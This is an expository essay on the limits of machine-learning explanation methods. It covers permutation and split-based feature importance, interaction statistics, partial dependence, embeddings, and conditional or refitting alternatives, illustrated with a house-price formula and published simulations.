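# Limits of Feature Importance, Interaction Measures and Embeddings as Explanations of Machine Learning Models

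## What global explanation tools compute

Machine learning models turn recorded facts into predictions. For example, they can estimate a patient's risk of disease from measurements, or the price of a house from its description. Many accurate models consist of hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, too many for a person to follow, so analysts summarise them. A *global explanation* summarises how a model behaves over a whole dataset, while a *local explanation* concerns one prediction, such as the price of one house. Three global summaries are widely used: a list that ranks the model's inputs by importance, a statistic for how strongly two inputs act together, and a two-dimensional map of the data.

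### A house-price model

A trained model is a function. It takes the values of several *features* (input variables such as floor area or age) and returns a prediction. Training selects the function from a large family of candidates by bringing its predictions close to known outcomes. Suppose that training on house sales produces this formula, with prices in thousands of dollars, area in square metres and distance to the city centre in kilometres:

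$$\text{price} = 50 + 3 \times \text{area} - 0.2 \times \text{area} \times \text{distance}$$

The training data also included the number of rooms, which the formula does not use. Here are three houses that were not in the training data.

| House | Area | Rooms | Distance | Predicted price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 1 | 218 | 210 |
| B | 100 | 4 | 5 | 250 | 260 |
| C | 160 | 6 | 9 | 242 | 240 |

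A *loss function* assigns a number to each prediction error. Under squared error the three losses are 64, 100 and 4, which average 56. A flexible model can drive its average loss on the training rows close to zero by memorising their prices, so analysts measure loss on *held-out data*, rows like these three that they kept out of training. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that most interpretation tools describe the model, so they help explain the housing market only to the extent that the model predicts well on new houses.

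The formula above is its own explanation because a person can read it. The same is true of short linear regressions and small decision trees. A model made of five hundred trees is too large to read, so the analyst needs a *post-hoc explanation*, a summary she computes after training without changing the model, often by feeding it altered rows and recording its predictions. The line between built-in and post-hoc explanations is not sharp. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) counts random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, among the models with built-in explanations, because training a forest also produces importance scores. But *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), which introduced the method, calls a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

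### A ranked list, an interaction statistic and a map

To partly understand how a random forest makes predictions, Breiman proposed what is now called permutation importance, which measures how much the model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows. Applied to the three houses, the method ranks area first, distance second and rooms last. The number of rooms scores exactly zero because it does not appear in the formula. Analysts usually show such a ranking as a bar chart with one bar per feature.

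The list doesn't show how area and distance combine. In the formula, an extra square metre adds 2,800 dollars to the predicted price at one kilometre from the centre but only 1,200 dollars at nine kilometres. This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of another. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) uses this definition and introduces the H-statistic, which measures roughly the share of two features' joint effect that their separate effects don't capture. It equals zero when the model contains no interaction between them. In one of the paper's examples, a model of house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, the statistic identified interactions between the number of rooms and air pollution, and between the number of rooms and the pupil–teacher ratio in local schools.

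An *embedding* gives every row of a table a position on the page, with similar rows close together, and needs neither an outcome nor a predictive model. A map of several thousand houses might show city flats in one clump and suburban villas in another. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) presents the most influential embedding method, t-SNE, for data with anywhere from about 30 columns (measurements of cell nuclei in breast cancer research) to thousands (the pixels of an image). Biologists now make such maps of single cells, with one row per cell and one column per gene. t-SNE can also be applied to a neural network's *internal representation*, the list of intermediate numbers that the network computes for each row on the way to a prediction. Closeness on the map then reflects how similarly the network encodes two houses, which may differ from how similar the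 houses are.

### Partial dependence and the two ways to replace a value

An importance score gives a size without a direction. For the direction, analysts draw a *partial dependence* curve, which goes back to Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, and which also supplies the raw material for the H-statistic. Choose a feature, or a small set of features $S$, and a value $x_S$ to examine. Put that value into every row, leave the row's other entries $x_{i,-S}$ alone, and average the $n$ predictions:

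$$\mathrm{PD}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_S,\, x_{i,-S})$$

For an area of 160 square metres, the three houses get predictions of 498, 370 and 242, with an average of 370. The average is 250 at 100 square metres and 170 at 60. The curve is a straight line that rises by 2,000 dollars per square metre, but the model applies that rate only to houses five kilometres from the centre. *Greedy Function Approximation* shows that partial dependence describes a feature's contribution completely when that contribution is added to that of the other features or multiplied by it. Otherwise, partial dependence is an average that can hide large differences between rows. Setting two features at once gives a surface instead of a curve and shows some of those differences. *Partial Dependence Plots*, from the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, presents four single-feature plots, including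 median income and house age, and one two-feature plot for a model of Californian house prices.

The calculation at 160 square metres gave house A, with its two rooms and central location, the floor area of a villa. There may be no such house. This is *marginal replacement*: the new value comes from the feature's overall distribution, without regard to the rest of the row. *Conditional replacement* draws the new value from those that are plausible given the rest of the row, so that house A might get 50 or 70 square metres but not 160. In the notation of Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, where $X_j$ is the feature, $X_{-j}$ all the others and $\tilde X_j$ the replacement, the two schemes are

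$$\text{marginal: } \tilde X_j \sim P(X_j) \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } \tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j})$$

Marginal and conditional replacement both break the link between the replaced value and the outcome, except that conditional replacement keeps the part carried by the other features. Shuffling a column is marginal replacement, so permutation importance also creates rows with unrealistic combinations of feature values. The model has to *extrapolate* on those rows, predicting where it had little or no training data.

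A conditional curve averages predictions only over houses that really have the given area, so it mixes the effect of area with the effects of features correlated with it. Friedman had already noticed this drawback when choosing how to average. With three rows, each average is one house's prediction, and the curve runs through 218, 250 and 242. It falls at the end because the largest house is also the most remote, even though the formula raises the price with area at every distance in the table. The marginal curve isolates the formula's response to area, but it uses predictions for imaginary houses to do so.

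Researchers have debated this choice mostly in connection with Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among the features, where the marginal scheme is called "interventional" and the conditional one "observational" or "conditional". "Interventional" here means changing the model's input, not the real world. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes because they think conditioning confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because marginal replacement tests the model on inputs that never occur in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision of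 the bank's particular model, while a biologist searching for genes behind a drug response cares little about the particular model and much more about the correlations that several models could exploit. Choosing by purpose seems right, provided the analyst states the purpose before looking at the scores.

### Three questions behind one score

Readers take a single importance score as the answer to several questions. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these questions by considering what it would mean for a feature to have no importance. The number of rooms in the house-price example shows how much the answers can differ.

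**What does this model use?** Here zero means that changing the feature never changes a prediction, and zero is the correct answer for rooms. But "use" has two senses, because a model can respond to a feature without gaining any accuracy from it. In an extreme example, Molnar and colleagues trained a model on twenty columns of random numbers to predict an unrelated target. The overfitted model responds to those columns, so a measure of influence on predictions detects them, while permutation importance on held-out data, which is based on loss, shows them all as irrelevant. An auditor worried about what drives decisions needs the measure of influence, while someone deciding which measurements help accuracy needs the one based on loss.

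**What could any good predictor use?** Rooms and area rise together in the table, so another analyst could drop area and price the houses quite well from rooms and distance. The zero for rooms is therefore a fact about one formula and not about the housing market. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance with no reference to a particular fitted model:

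$$\psi_s = V(f_0, P_0) - V(f_{0,s}, P_0)$$

In this expression $P_0$ is the population, $V$ measures how well a function predicts in it, $f_0$ is the best possible predictor that uses all the features, and $f_{0,s}$ is the best one without the features in the set $s$. Both ideal predictors are unknown, so an analyst estimates them by training one model on all the features and another without those in $s$. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call the population quantity intrinsic and its fitted-model counterpart extrinsic. Under squared error, the extrinsic value exceeds the intrinsic one by the excess error of the model trained without $s$, minus the excess error of the model trained on all the features. A poor model can therefore make the extrinsic value larger or smaller than the intrinsic one, but the two nearly coincide when both models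 are close to ideal.

"Could use" is still ambiguous. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor with a panel of biomarkers may want to know which ones relate to the disease at all, which ones she must measure even when she has all the others, and which ones a cheaper subset could replace. The number of rooms is informative alone but nearly redundant once the area is known. The reverse also happens. If the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone helps predict it, but together they determine it exactly. Ewald and colleagues therefore conclude that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time.

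**What causes the outcome?** Suppose the owner of house A puts up a wall that turns two rooms into three, leaving floor area and location unchanged. Few houses in a typical dataset differ only in room count, so the data hold little evidence on whether the price would rise. In causal inference, the question is about $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x))$, the distribution of the outcome $Y$ if someone sets the feature to $x$, rather than observing it at $x$. According to *FADO* (2026), predictive attribution identifies the features that a model uses for its predictions, while causal attribution identifies the features on which to intervene. Neither a careful importance score nor a transparent model can answer the causal question without further assumptions. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance scores, warns that these scores do not imply causal effects. *Leo Breiman,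 the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) notes that a model can be interpretable and have no causal interpretation.

### Why there is seldom a right answer to check against

Analysts can check a price prediction against held-out sale prices, but no column in the dataset records how important floor area was. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two possible standards for importance: the features responsible for the outcome in the *data-generating process*, the mechanism that produced the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. Researchers usually lack the first because it is what they hope to discover. The second is hard to measure even with full access to the model, because the analyst must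 remove a feature to measure its influence. This normally means replacing its value with another, which may produce a row unlike any real one. Even complete knowledge of the house-price formula does not determine how important area is, because the marginal and conditional curves both follow from the formula without error, yet only one of them gives the largest house the highest price.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that image classifiers may rely on shortcuts far from human intuition, so human judgment cannot be the standard for a correct explanation of what the network does either. Embeddings lack even the usual check on held-out data. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running their method several times and keeping the best map, because the aim is to see structure in the data at hand, not to generalise to new data.

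Critics of these tools therefore rely on simulations, theorems and stability tests. In a simulation, the researcher specifies the process that generates the data. Friedman and Popescu simulated 100 features, only eight of which affected the outcome. Chen and colleagues kept real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated only the drug response, as a sum over 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise. Even when the process is known, it can be unclear what a trained model has learned from it, since several models can predict equally well in different ways. *XAI-Units* (2025) removes that doubt by pairing each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model whose correct attributions follow from its construction. A tool that fails on such a model has a real defect, but these tests are less realistic, so passing them doesn't guarantee that the tool will work on data such as hospital records.

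Theorems apply more generally than any single simulation. A proof can establish that a zero score implies irrelevance under stated conditions, and one counterexample refutes the claim that it always does. Analysts often cannot confirm in their own data that the proof's conditions hold, such as independent features or an optimal model.

An analyst can test an explanation's stability without knowing the correct explanation. The analyst draws a new training sample, adds a little noise or changes the random seed, then recomputes the explanation and compares it with the original. Gan and colleagues treat stability as a prerequisite for reliability because they reason that an explanation that changes drastically after a small disturbance is unlikely to be right. Stability does not guarantee reliability, however. Raskutti and colleagues observe that a conclusion about importance can be perfectly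 stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance.

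## Why permutation importance overstates correlated features

Permutation importance is cheap and works with any model, because it needs only the model's predictions and some rows with known outcomes. For feature $j$ the procedure is:

1. Compute the model's average loss on the rows as they are.
2. Shuffle column $j$ among the rows, leaving the outcomes and all other columns in place.
3. Feed the altered rows to the same model, without retraining it, and compute the average loss again.
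4. Subtract the first average from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new shuffles and average the results.

For a single shuffle $\pi$ of $n$ rows, the score is

$$\mathrm{VI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss function and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ after the shuffle. Take the three houses and move every floor area up one row, so that house A gets 100 square metres, B gets 160 and C gets 60. The average squared error rises from 56 to 13,475, which makes the score 13,419. The same move in the distance column gives 25,365 and would put distance ahead of area. Averaging over all six possible orders of each column gives 15,115 for area and 11,719 for distance, so area leads after all. Luck matters less with thousands of rows, but it is the reason for step 5.

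In a random forest, each tree trains on a random sample of the rows. The rows left out of that sample, called *out-of-bag* rows, serve as the tree's held-out data.

### The score of a linear model

For one kind of model, algebra gives the expected score exactly. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, consider a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$, fitted by least squares and scored by squared error on its training rows. If the shuffle replaces $x_{ij}$ with $x'_{ij}$, the prediction for row $i$ changes by $\beta_j(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})$. With $r_i$ for the original error $y_i - f(x_i)$, the loss on that row rises by

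$$\beta_j^2\,(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})^2 + 2\,r_i\,\beta_j\,(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})$$

The second term averages to zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature. In the first term, the squared difference between a column's values and a random reshuffling of them averages twice the column's variance. The expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{VI}_j] = 2\,\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

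In a linear model, a feature's score is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. A feature spread uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives a score of 2/12, or 0.167, and a coefficient of 1.5 gives 2 × 2.25/12, or 0.375. The formula doesn't include the correlation between features, so if a linear model has the right coefficients, shuffling ranks features of equal variance correctly however strongly they are correlated. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) had already derived the score for additive models, and it warns that the result depends strongly on additivity.

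### Rows that do not occur

Suppose two features both range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. On a scatter plot, the training rows lie in a band along the diagonal. Shuffling one feature spreads the rows over the whole square, including the two corners where no training row lies. A large part of the importance score then depends on how the model extrapolates to those corners.

In real datasets, shuffling a feature can create impossible rows. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model includes both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status means predicting for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov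 Telescopes* (2026) describes a density feature from gamma-ray astronomy, defined as the logarithm of an image's brightness divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling it produces events whose density is inconsistent with their brightness, width and length. Computing the usual Shapley values also involves evaluating the model on such rows.

A linear model extends the same slope into regions without training data, so its predictions there are still good if the true relationship is linear. Flexible models have no fixed slope to extend, so their predictions there may be poor.

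### The ten-feature simulation

Hooker and Mentch tested this on data for which they knew the correct feature ranking. They drew ten features uniformly between 0 and 1 and computed the outcome as a weighted sum of them plus a little noise (standard deviation 0.1). They correlated the first two features with a Gaussian copula, which keeps each one uniform, and left the other eight independent. The last column below shows the values given by the formula for linear models.

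| Features | Coefficient | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ (the linked pair) | 1 | 0.167 |
| $x_3, x_4, x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 |

Each of the simulation's 50 repetitions generated 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and ranked the features by permutation importance. With no correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, all three models gave the correct order, including the tie among the first five features. With the correlation parameter at 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is a fifth larger than theirs. The linear model still gave the correct order.

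Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with other software and got a different result for the neural network. Only the forest inflated the importance of the correlated pair, while the network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear function almost perfectly. The forest's error was 0.12. Whether correlation inflates importance therefore depends on what the model has learned to do away from the data, which the analyst usually can't see.

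### How a forest gives credit to a feature that does nothing

A smaller experiment by Hooker and Mentch shows how this happens. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. A tree divides the square of feature values into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each leaf. Consider a row with both features at 0.9 and an outcome near 0.9. Shuffling changes $x_2$ to 0.1, which moves the row to a corner with no training data. The leaf covering this corner must still contain training rows, and these all lie near the diagonal. In some trees the leaf extends upwards to rows near (0.9, 0.9) and predicts about 0.9. In others it extends sideways to rows near (0.1, 0.1) and predicts about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees are of the second kind, the forest predicts 0.7 instead of 0.9, so the error rises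 and $x_2$ gets a positive importance score.

Those trees add little error on ordinary rows, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal and a split on either gives much the same prediction. Training therefore does little to remove them.

Trees can also split on a feature that has no effect of its own but is correlated with features that do, because the first split considers one feature at a time and favours whichever correlates best with the outcome. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated twelve features, the first four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, reran this design and found that the fourth feature, despite its coefficient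 of zero, had a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, compared with −0.36 for an independent feature with a coefficient of −5.

The inflation was worst when each split could choose among only a few randomly selected features, because the influential ones were then often unavailable. It nearly vanished when no feature affected the outcome, because correlated features gain this extra importance only through their correlation with a feature that does.

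Strobl and colleagues describe the same problem as a test of the wrong hypothesis. Shuffling a column breaks its links with both the outcome and the other features. Breaking either link can produce a positive score, although the analyst normally cares only about the link with the outcome.

Neural networks inflate the importance score for a different reason. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the two-feature data, and the networks' predictions varied much more from one to the next in the empty corners than along the diagonal. This variation adds to the error after a shuffle.

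### Sample size, strength of dependence and type of model

More data helps most when the correlation is weak. In a variant of the ten-feature simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of the linked pair to 0.8, so that both should rank below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample from 100 to 5,000 rows. In small samples, any correlation made the pair look more important than those three features. As the sample grew, the error disappeared at low correlations but only shrank at high ones. Counting from the least important feature, the coefficients imply an average rank of 4 for the pair, but at high correlations it never fell below 5.

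An analyst can check a forest for this problem. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) measures how far each shuffled row lies from the training rows that share its leaves, then compares this distance with the one produced by shuffling an extra column of independent random numbers. In simulations with 500 rows, the test clearly flagged features with a correlation of 0.75 and found much less extrapolation at 0.25. It also flagged the sine and cosine of a random angle, a pair that a table of correlation coefficients would miss because their correlation is zero, even though each almost determines the other. The test loses power as the number of features grows, well before that number reaches the thousands common in gene data.

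Foote and Krizanc also report that ordinary permutation scores were far higher than conditional scores, and they treat the conditional scores as the true importances. This gap is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the distances are, because conditional scores fall as correlation rises, even for a linear model that extrapolates perfectly.

Permutation importance can overstate a correlated feature more in a linear regression than in a random forest. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms to the Boston housing data, and it explained about 92% of the variance in held-out house values. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is 84. When they restricted the shuffle to more plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72 with one method and 54 with another. Shuffling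 affected their random forest much less. A forest's predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they cannot leave the range of those outcomes, whereas the regression's products of two features can push its predictions far outside it.

Correlation can also lower scores. Suppose the outcome depends on one uniform feature with a coefficient of 1, and the table contains a near-copy of it. A model that gives each a coefficient of 0.5 predicts just as well, but by the formula for linear models each scores 0.042, a quarter of the 0.167 that the original feature would score with a coefficient of 1. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) treats this masking as the main problem with forest importance. Overstatement and understatement can occur in the same table, so an analyst who knows only that two features are correlated can't tell whether to adjust their scores up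 or down.

### The separate bias of split-based importance

Many tree libraries report a different score by default, and it has a bias that doesn't require any correlation. When a tree grows, each split reduces *impurity*, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a group of rows are. For classes with shares $p_k$, the usual measure is the Gini index, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$. A split of node $m$ into a left part $l$ and a right part $r$ reduces impurity by

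$$\Delta = \omega_m H(m) - \omega_l H(l) - \omega_r H(r)$$

where $H$ is the impurity and $\omega$ the share of all rows in each node. *Split-based importance*, also called Gini importance, adds up these reductions over all splits on a feature and averages the totals over the trees.

The tree-building algorithm tests every possible split and keeps the best, so a feature with more possible splits is more likely to score well by chance. Two unordered categories allow one split, four allow seven and twenty allow 524,287. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the outcome, split-based importance still strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. They then let the two-category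 feature shift the probability of the outcome from 0.3 to 0.7, but its average score barely rose and the measure failed to identify it as relevant.

Permutation importance did better in the same test. It averaged about zero for useless features, though its scores varied most for the one with 20 categories. In a standard forest, it ranked the informative feature first in 93% of runs, but in only 19% when the effect was weaker (a shift from 0.45 to 0.55). Strobl and colleagues recommend trees that choose features by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. They also recommend drawing each tree's rows without replacement, because the usual sampling with replacement exaggerates chance associations. These changes raised the two rates to 99% and 37%.

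*Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2019) attributes the bias to overfitting, because the same rows are used to choose a split and to measure its benefit. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The random column ranked third by scikit-learn's default importance score. When they corrected the score by including each tree's out-of-bag rows in the impurity calculation, the random column's score fell to about zero.

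They also ran a deliberately hard simulation in which only one of ten features was informative, and that feature was binary. With deep trees, the default score ranked it last in every run. The corrected score gave it an average rank of 1.55 when the outcome was numerical and 1.69 when it was a class. An earlier correction, in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018), gave it average ranks of 2.46 and 1.93.

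The bias towards features with many split points can therefore be largely fixed with little effort, but the correction does not extend to correlated features. Zhou and Hooker prove that a feature's expected score is zero if the feature is independent of the outcome within every rectangular region of the feature space. A feature that merely correlates with an influential one does not meet that condition.

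### When the score answers the right question

In the two-feature experiment, $x_2$ had no effect on the outcome, but the importance it received accurately described the forest, whose predictions change when $x_2$ changes and $x_1$ does not. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that an importance measure can only be expected to interpret the model at hand, and that a poor model is not a flaw in the measure. They still reject ordinary shuffling for strongly correlated features because it relies on predictions far from the training data.

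That objection is weaker if the model will be used on such rows. Molnar and colleagues accept extrapolation as the correct choice for studying how sensitive a model is outside its data. Correlations can also disappear after training, for instance when a factory starts separately controlling two settings that used to move together. Nicodemus and colleagues argue that inflated scores may be an advantage in a first screening of genetic markers. These markers are usually correlated because they lie close together on the genome, so a cluster of inflated scores can help to locate the causal variant.

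The defence covers only the model under study. Another model with the same accuracy might ignore $x_2$, so some researchers report the range of a feature's importance across all good models, known as model class reliance. The defence also doesn't help someone decide which features to collect. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, and temperature ranked high on the out-of-bag score. When they shuffled the temperature column and then trained a new forest, accuracy barely fell. The out-of-bag score is useful to an operator who already runs the first forest and worries about a broken thermometer, but an operator deciding whether to buy a thermometer needs the second result, which requires refitting or conditional replacement.

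## Importance measures that respect correlation, and what they cost

Conditional replacement and refitting both avoid impossible rows. Conditional replacement requires a model of how the features depend on each other, while refitting takes more computing time.

### Shuffling among similar rows

Strobl and colleagues designed a conditional version of permutation importance for random forests. For each tree, the algorithm selects the features associated with the one under study and collects the cut points where the tree splits them. These cut points divide the rows into cells, and the algorithm shuffles the feature only within each cell. If a tree splits the number of rooms at 3.5, houses with three or fewer rooms exchange floor areas only with each other.

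The user decides how strong an association must be before a feature helps to define the cells. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) treats this threshold as a way to adjust how conditional the scores are. A strict threshold leaves few cells and gives scores close to ordinary permutation importance, while a lenient one makes the scores more conditional. Two analysts who choose different thresholds can therefore get different conditional scores from the same forest.

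When Nicodemus and colleagues tested the conditional measure, two independent features usually scored higher than two correlated ones with coefficients of the same size. A conditional measure should produce this pattern, because each correlated feature adds less once the other is available, but they called it inflation and considered it inconsistent with the process that generated the data. A more worrying finding is that the independent features' scores varied a great deal between simulated datasets.

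### Permuting residuals and normal scores

A second method works with any model. The analyst predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors (the residuals) among the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. For the three houses, a straight line predicts areas of 57, 107 and 157 square metres from the number of rooms, with residuals of 3, −7 and 3. Shuffling these residuals can give house A an area of 50 or 60 square metres, but not 160.

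This works if the residuals are independent of the other features, which, as Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) note in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, is true of jointly normal features but not in general. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example with two features spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95, in which shuffling the residuals still pushes some values below 0 or above 1. Their algorithm therefore makes each feature normal first:

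1. Replace each value of every feature with its normal score, the value at the same quantile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the normal score of feature $j$ from the other features' scores with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original scale, again by matching quantiles.
5. Feed the new rows to the model and compute the rise in loss.

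Step 4 can only return values within the feature's observed range. If the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal, the new rows have the same joint distribution as the real ones.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces steps 2 and 3 with *knockoffs*, which are synthetic copies of the features generated without using the outcome. Swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Statisticians invented knockoffs to limit false discoveries when selecting features. The variant has a corresponding guarantee under the same assumption.

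For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that conditional replacement gives an expected score of

$$2\,\beta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid x_{-j})\big]$$

The formula for ordinary shuffling uses the feature's whole variance instead of only the part that the other features don't explain. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature test with the correlation parameter at 0.9, the unexplained part is about a fifth of the variance for each correlated feature, so the true conditional importance of each falls from 0.167 to about 0.033. That is lower than the importance of $x_7$, which has half their coefficient but is independent of all the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues came close to these values with the new algorithm for the linear model and the neural network, but the forest's scores varied more.

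They also tested two indices based on accumulated local effects, a method that moves a feature only within a narrow interval around its actual value. Neither matched the ground truth. The first was far off in both values and ranking, and the second gave the correlated pair the same score as $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, as if the pair were uncorrelated. The second result is wrong only if importance means conditional importance, because all five features have the same coefficient.

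In the linear regression for Boston house prices, this algorithm cut the score of ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, from about 220 to 0.72, and the crime rate's score from about 95 to 0.65. That left the property tax rate and access to highways as the most important features, as in the neural network. The knockoffs gave ZN a higher score of 54. Under the copula assumption both versions estimate the same number, so a 75-fold difference suggests that the assumption fails here or that the test set of about 100 rows is too small. ZN is zero in most of the neighbourhoods, so converting its quantiles cannot make it normally distributed.

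### Training again without the feature

The other approach needs no artificial rows. *Leave one covariate out*, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature), trains a second model without the feature and subtracts the first model's loss from the second's. Hooker and Mentch prefer to shuffle the feature's column and then train the second model on the shuffled data, so that both models have the same number of inputs. The shuffled column is only noise, so with enough data the second model learns to ignore it.

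Conditional replacement and refitting look like different ideas, but under squared error they have the same target. Hold all features except $X_j$ fixed, and the ideal prediction $f_0(X)$ still varies with $X_j$. A model without $X_j$ can at best predict the mean of that variation, which costs it the variance in extra loss. Conditional replacement makes a prediction from a second random draw instead, and the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. Therefore

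$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Conditional}_j \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_0(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]$$

Du and colleagues prove this equality and warn that it may fail for other loss functions. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) also derive it in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They use it to argue against the common view that the two measures are not comparable because one describes a model and the other a learning algorithm. They are right about ideal models, but only conditional replacement describes a particular model already in use, such as a bank's credit score.

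Refitting trains a new model for every feature, or several per feature if training involves randomness. Conditional replacement trains the predictive model only once, but it needs a way to sample each feature given the others. *xplainfi* offers several samplers for this. Its Gaussian sampler is fast but handles only continuous features. Its tree-based samplers also handle categorical features, though the most flexible of them requires more computation.

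Refitting tends to give noisier scores than conditional replacement. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that its scores varied more on daily bicycle rental data, and in the experiments in *AICO* (2025), LOCO flagged irrelevant features substantially more often than the other tests. This is probably because two separately trained models differ slightly even when the missing feature is useless, and these differences do not fully cancel. Conditional replacement also has a safeguard that refitting lacks, since with enough data it gives an irrelevant feature a score of zero if either the predictive model or the sampler is correct.

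### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose a table records floor area in both square metres and square feet, and both columns are rescaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome is the rescaled area plus noise with a variance of 0.01. The model gives each column a weight of one half, so its mean squared error is 0.01.

Given the area in square feet, only one value in square metres is possible, and the row already contains it. Conditional replacement therefore changes nothing, and the score for square metres is zero. Refitting without square metres moves the whole weight to square feet, and the new model predicts just as well, so that score is zero too. Square feet also scores zero on both measures, for the same reasons. If both columns are removed, the best prediction is the overall average, and the error rises from 0.01 to 0.093.

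| Rise in squared error | Square metres | Square feet | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| Conditional replacement | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Refitting | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

Du and colleagues show that the zeros occur however the model divides the weight. Near copies also score close to zero, because the score shrinks steadily as correlation rises. For two normal features with correlation $\rho$, the score is proportional to $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. Ewald and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus a little noise, where $X_4$ is a noisy copy of another feature, $X_3$. Conditional permutation and refitting both identified only $X_5$ as important, although $X_4$ has the same role in the formula.

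Correlation coefficients don't always reveal the problem. In another example from Du and colleagues, the features are $U$ and $U^2$, and their correlation is zero because $U$ is symmetric around zero. If the outcome depends only on $U^2$, both features get a score of zero, because $U$ determines $U^2$ and adds nothing to a model that already has $U^2$.

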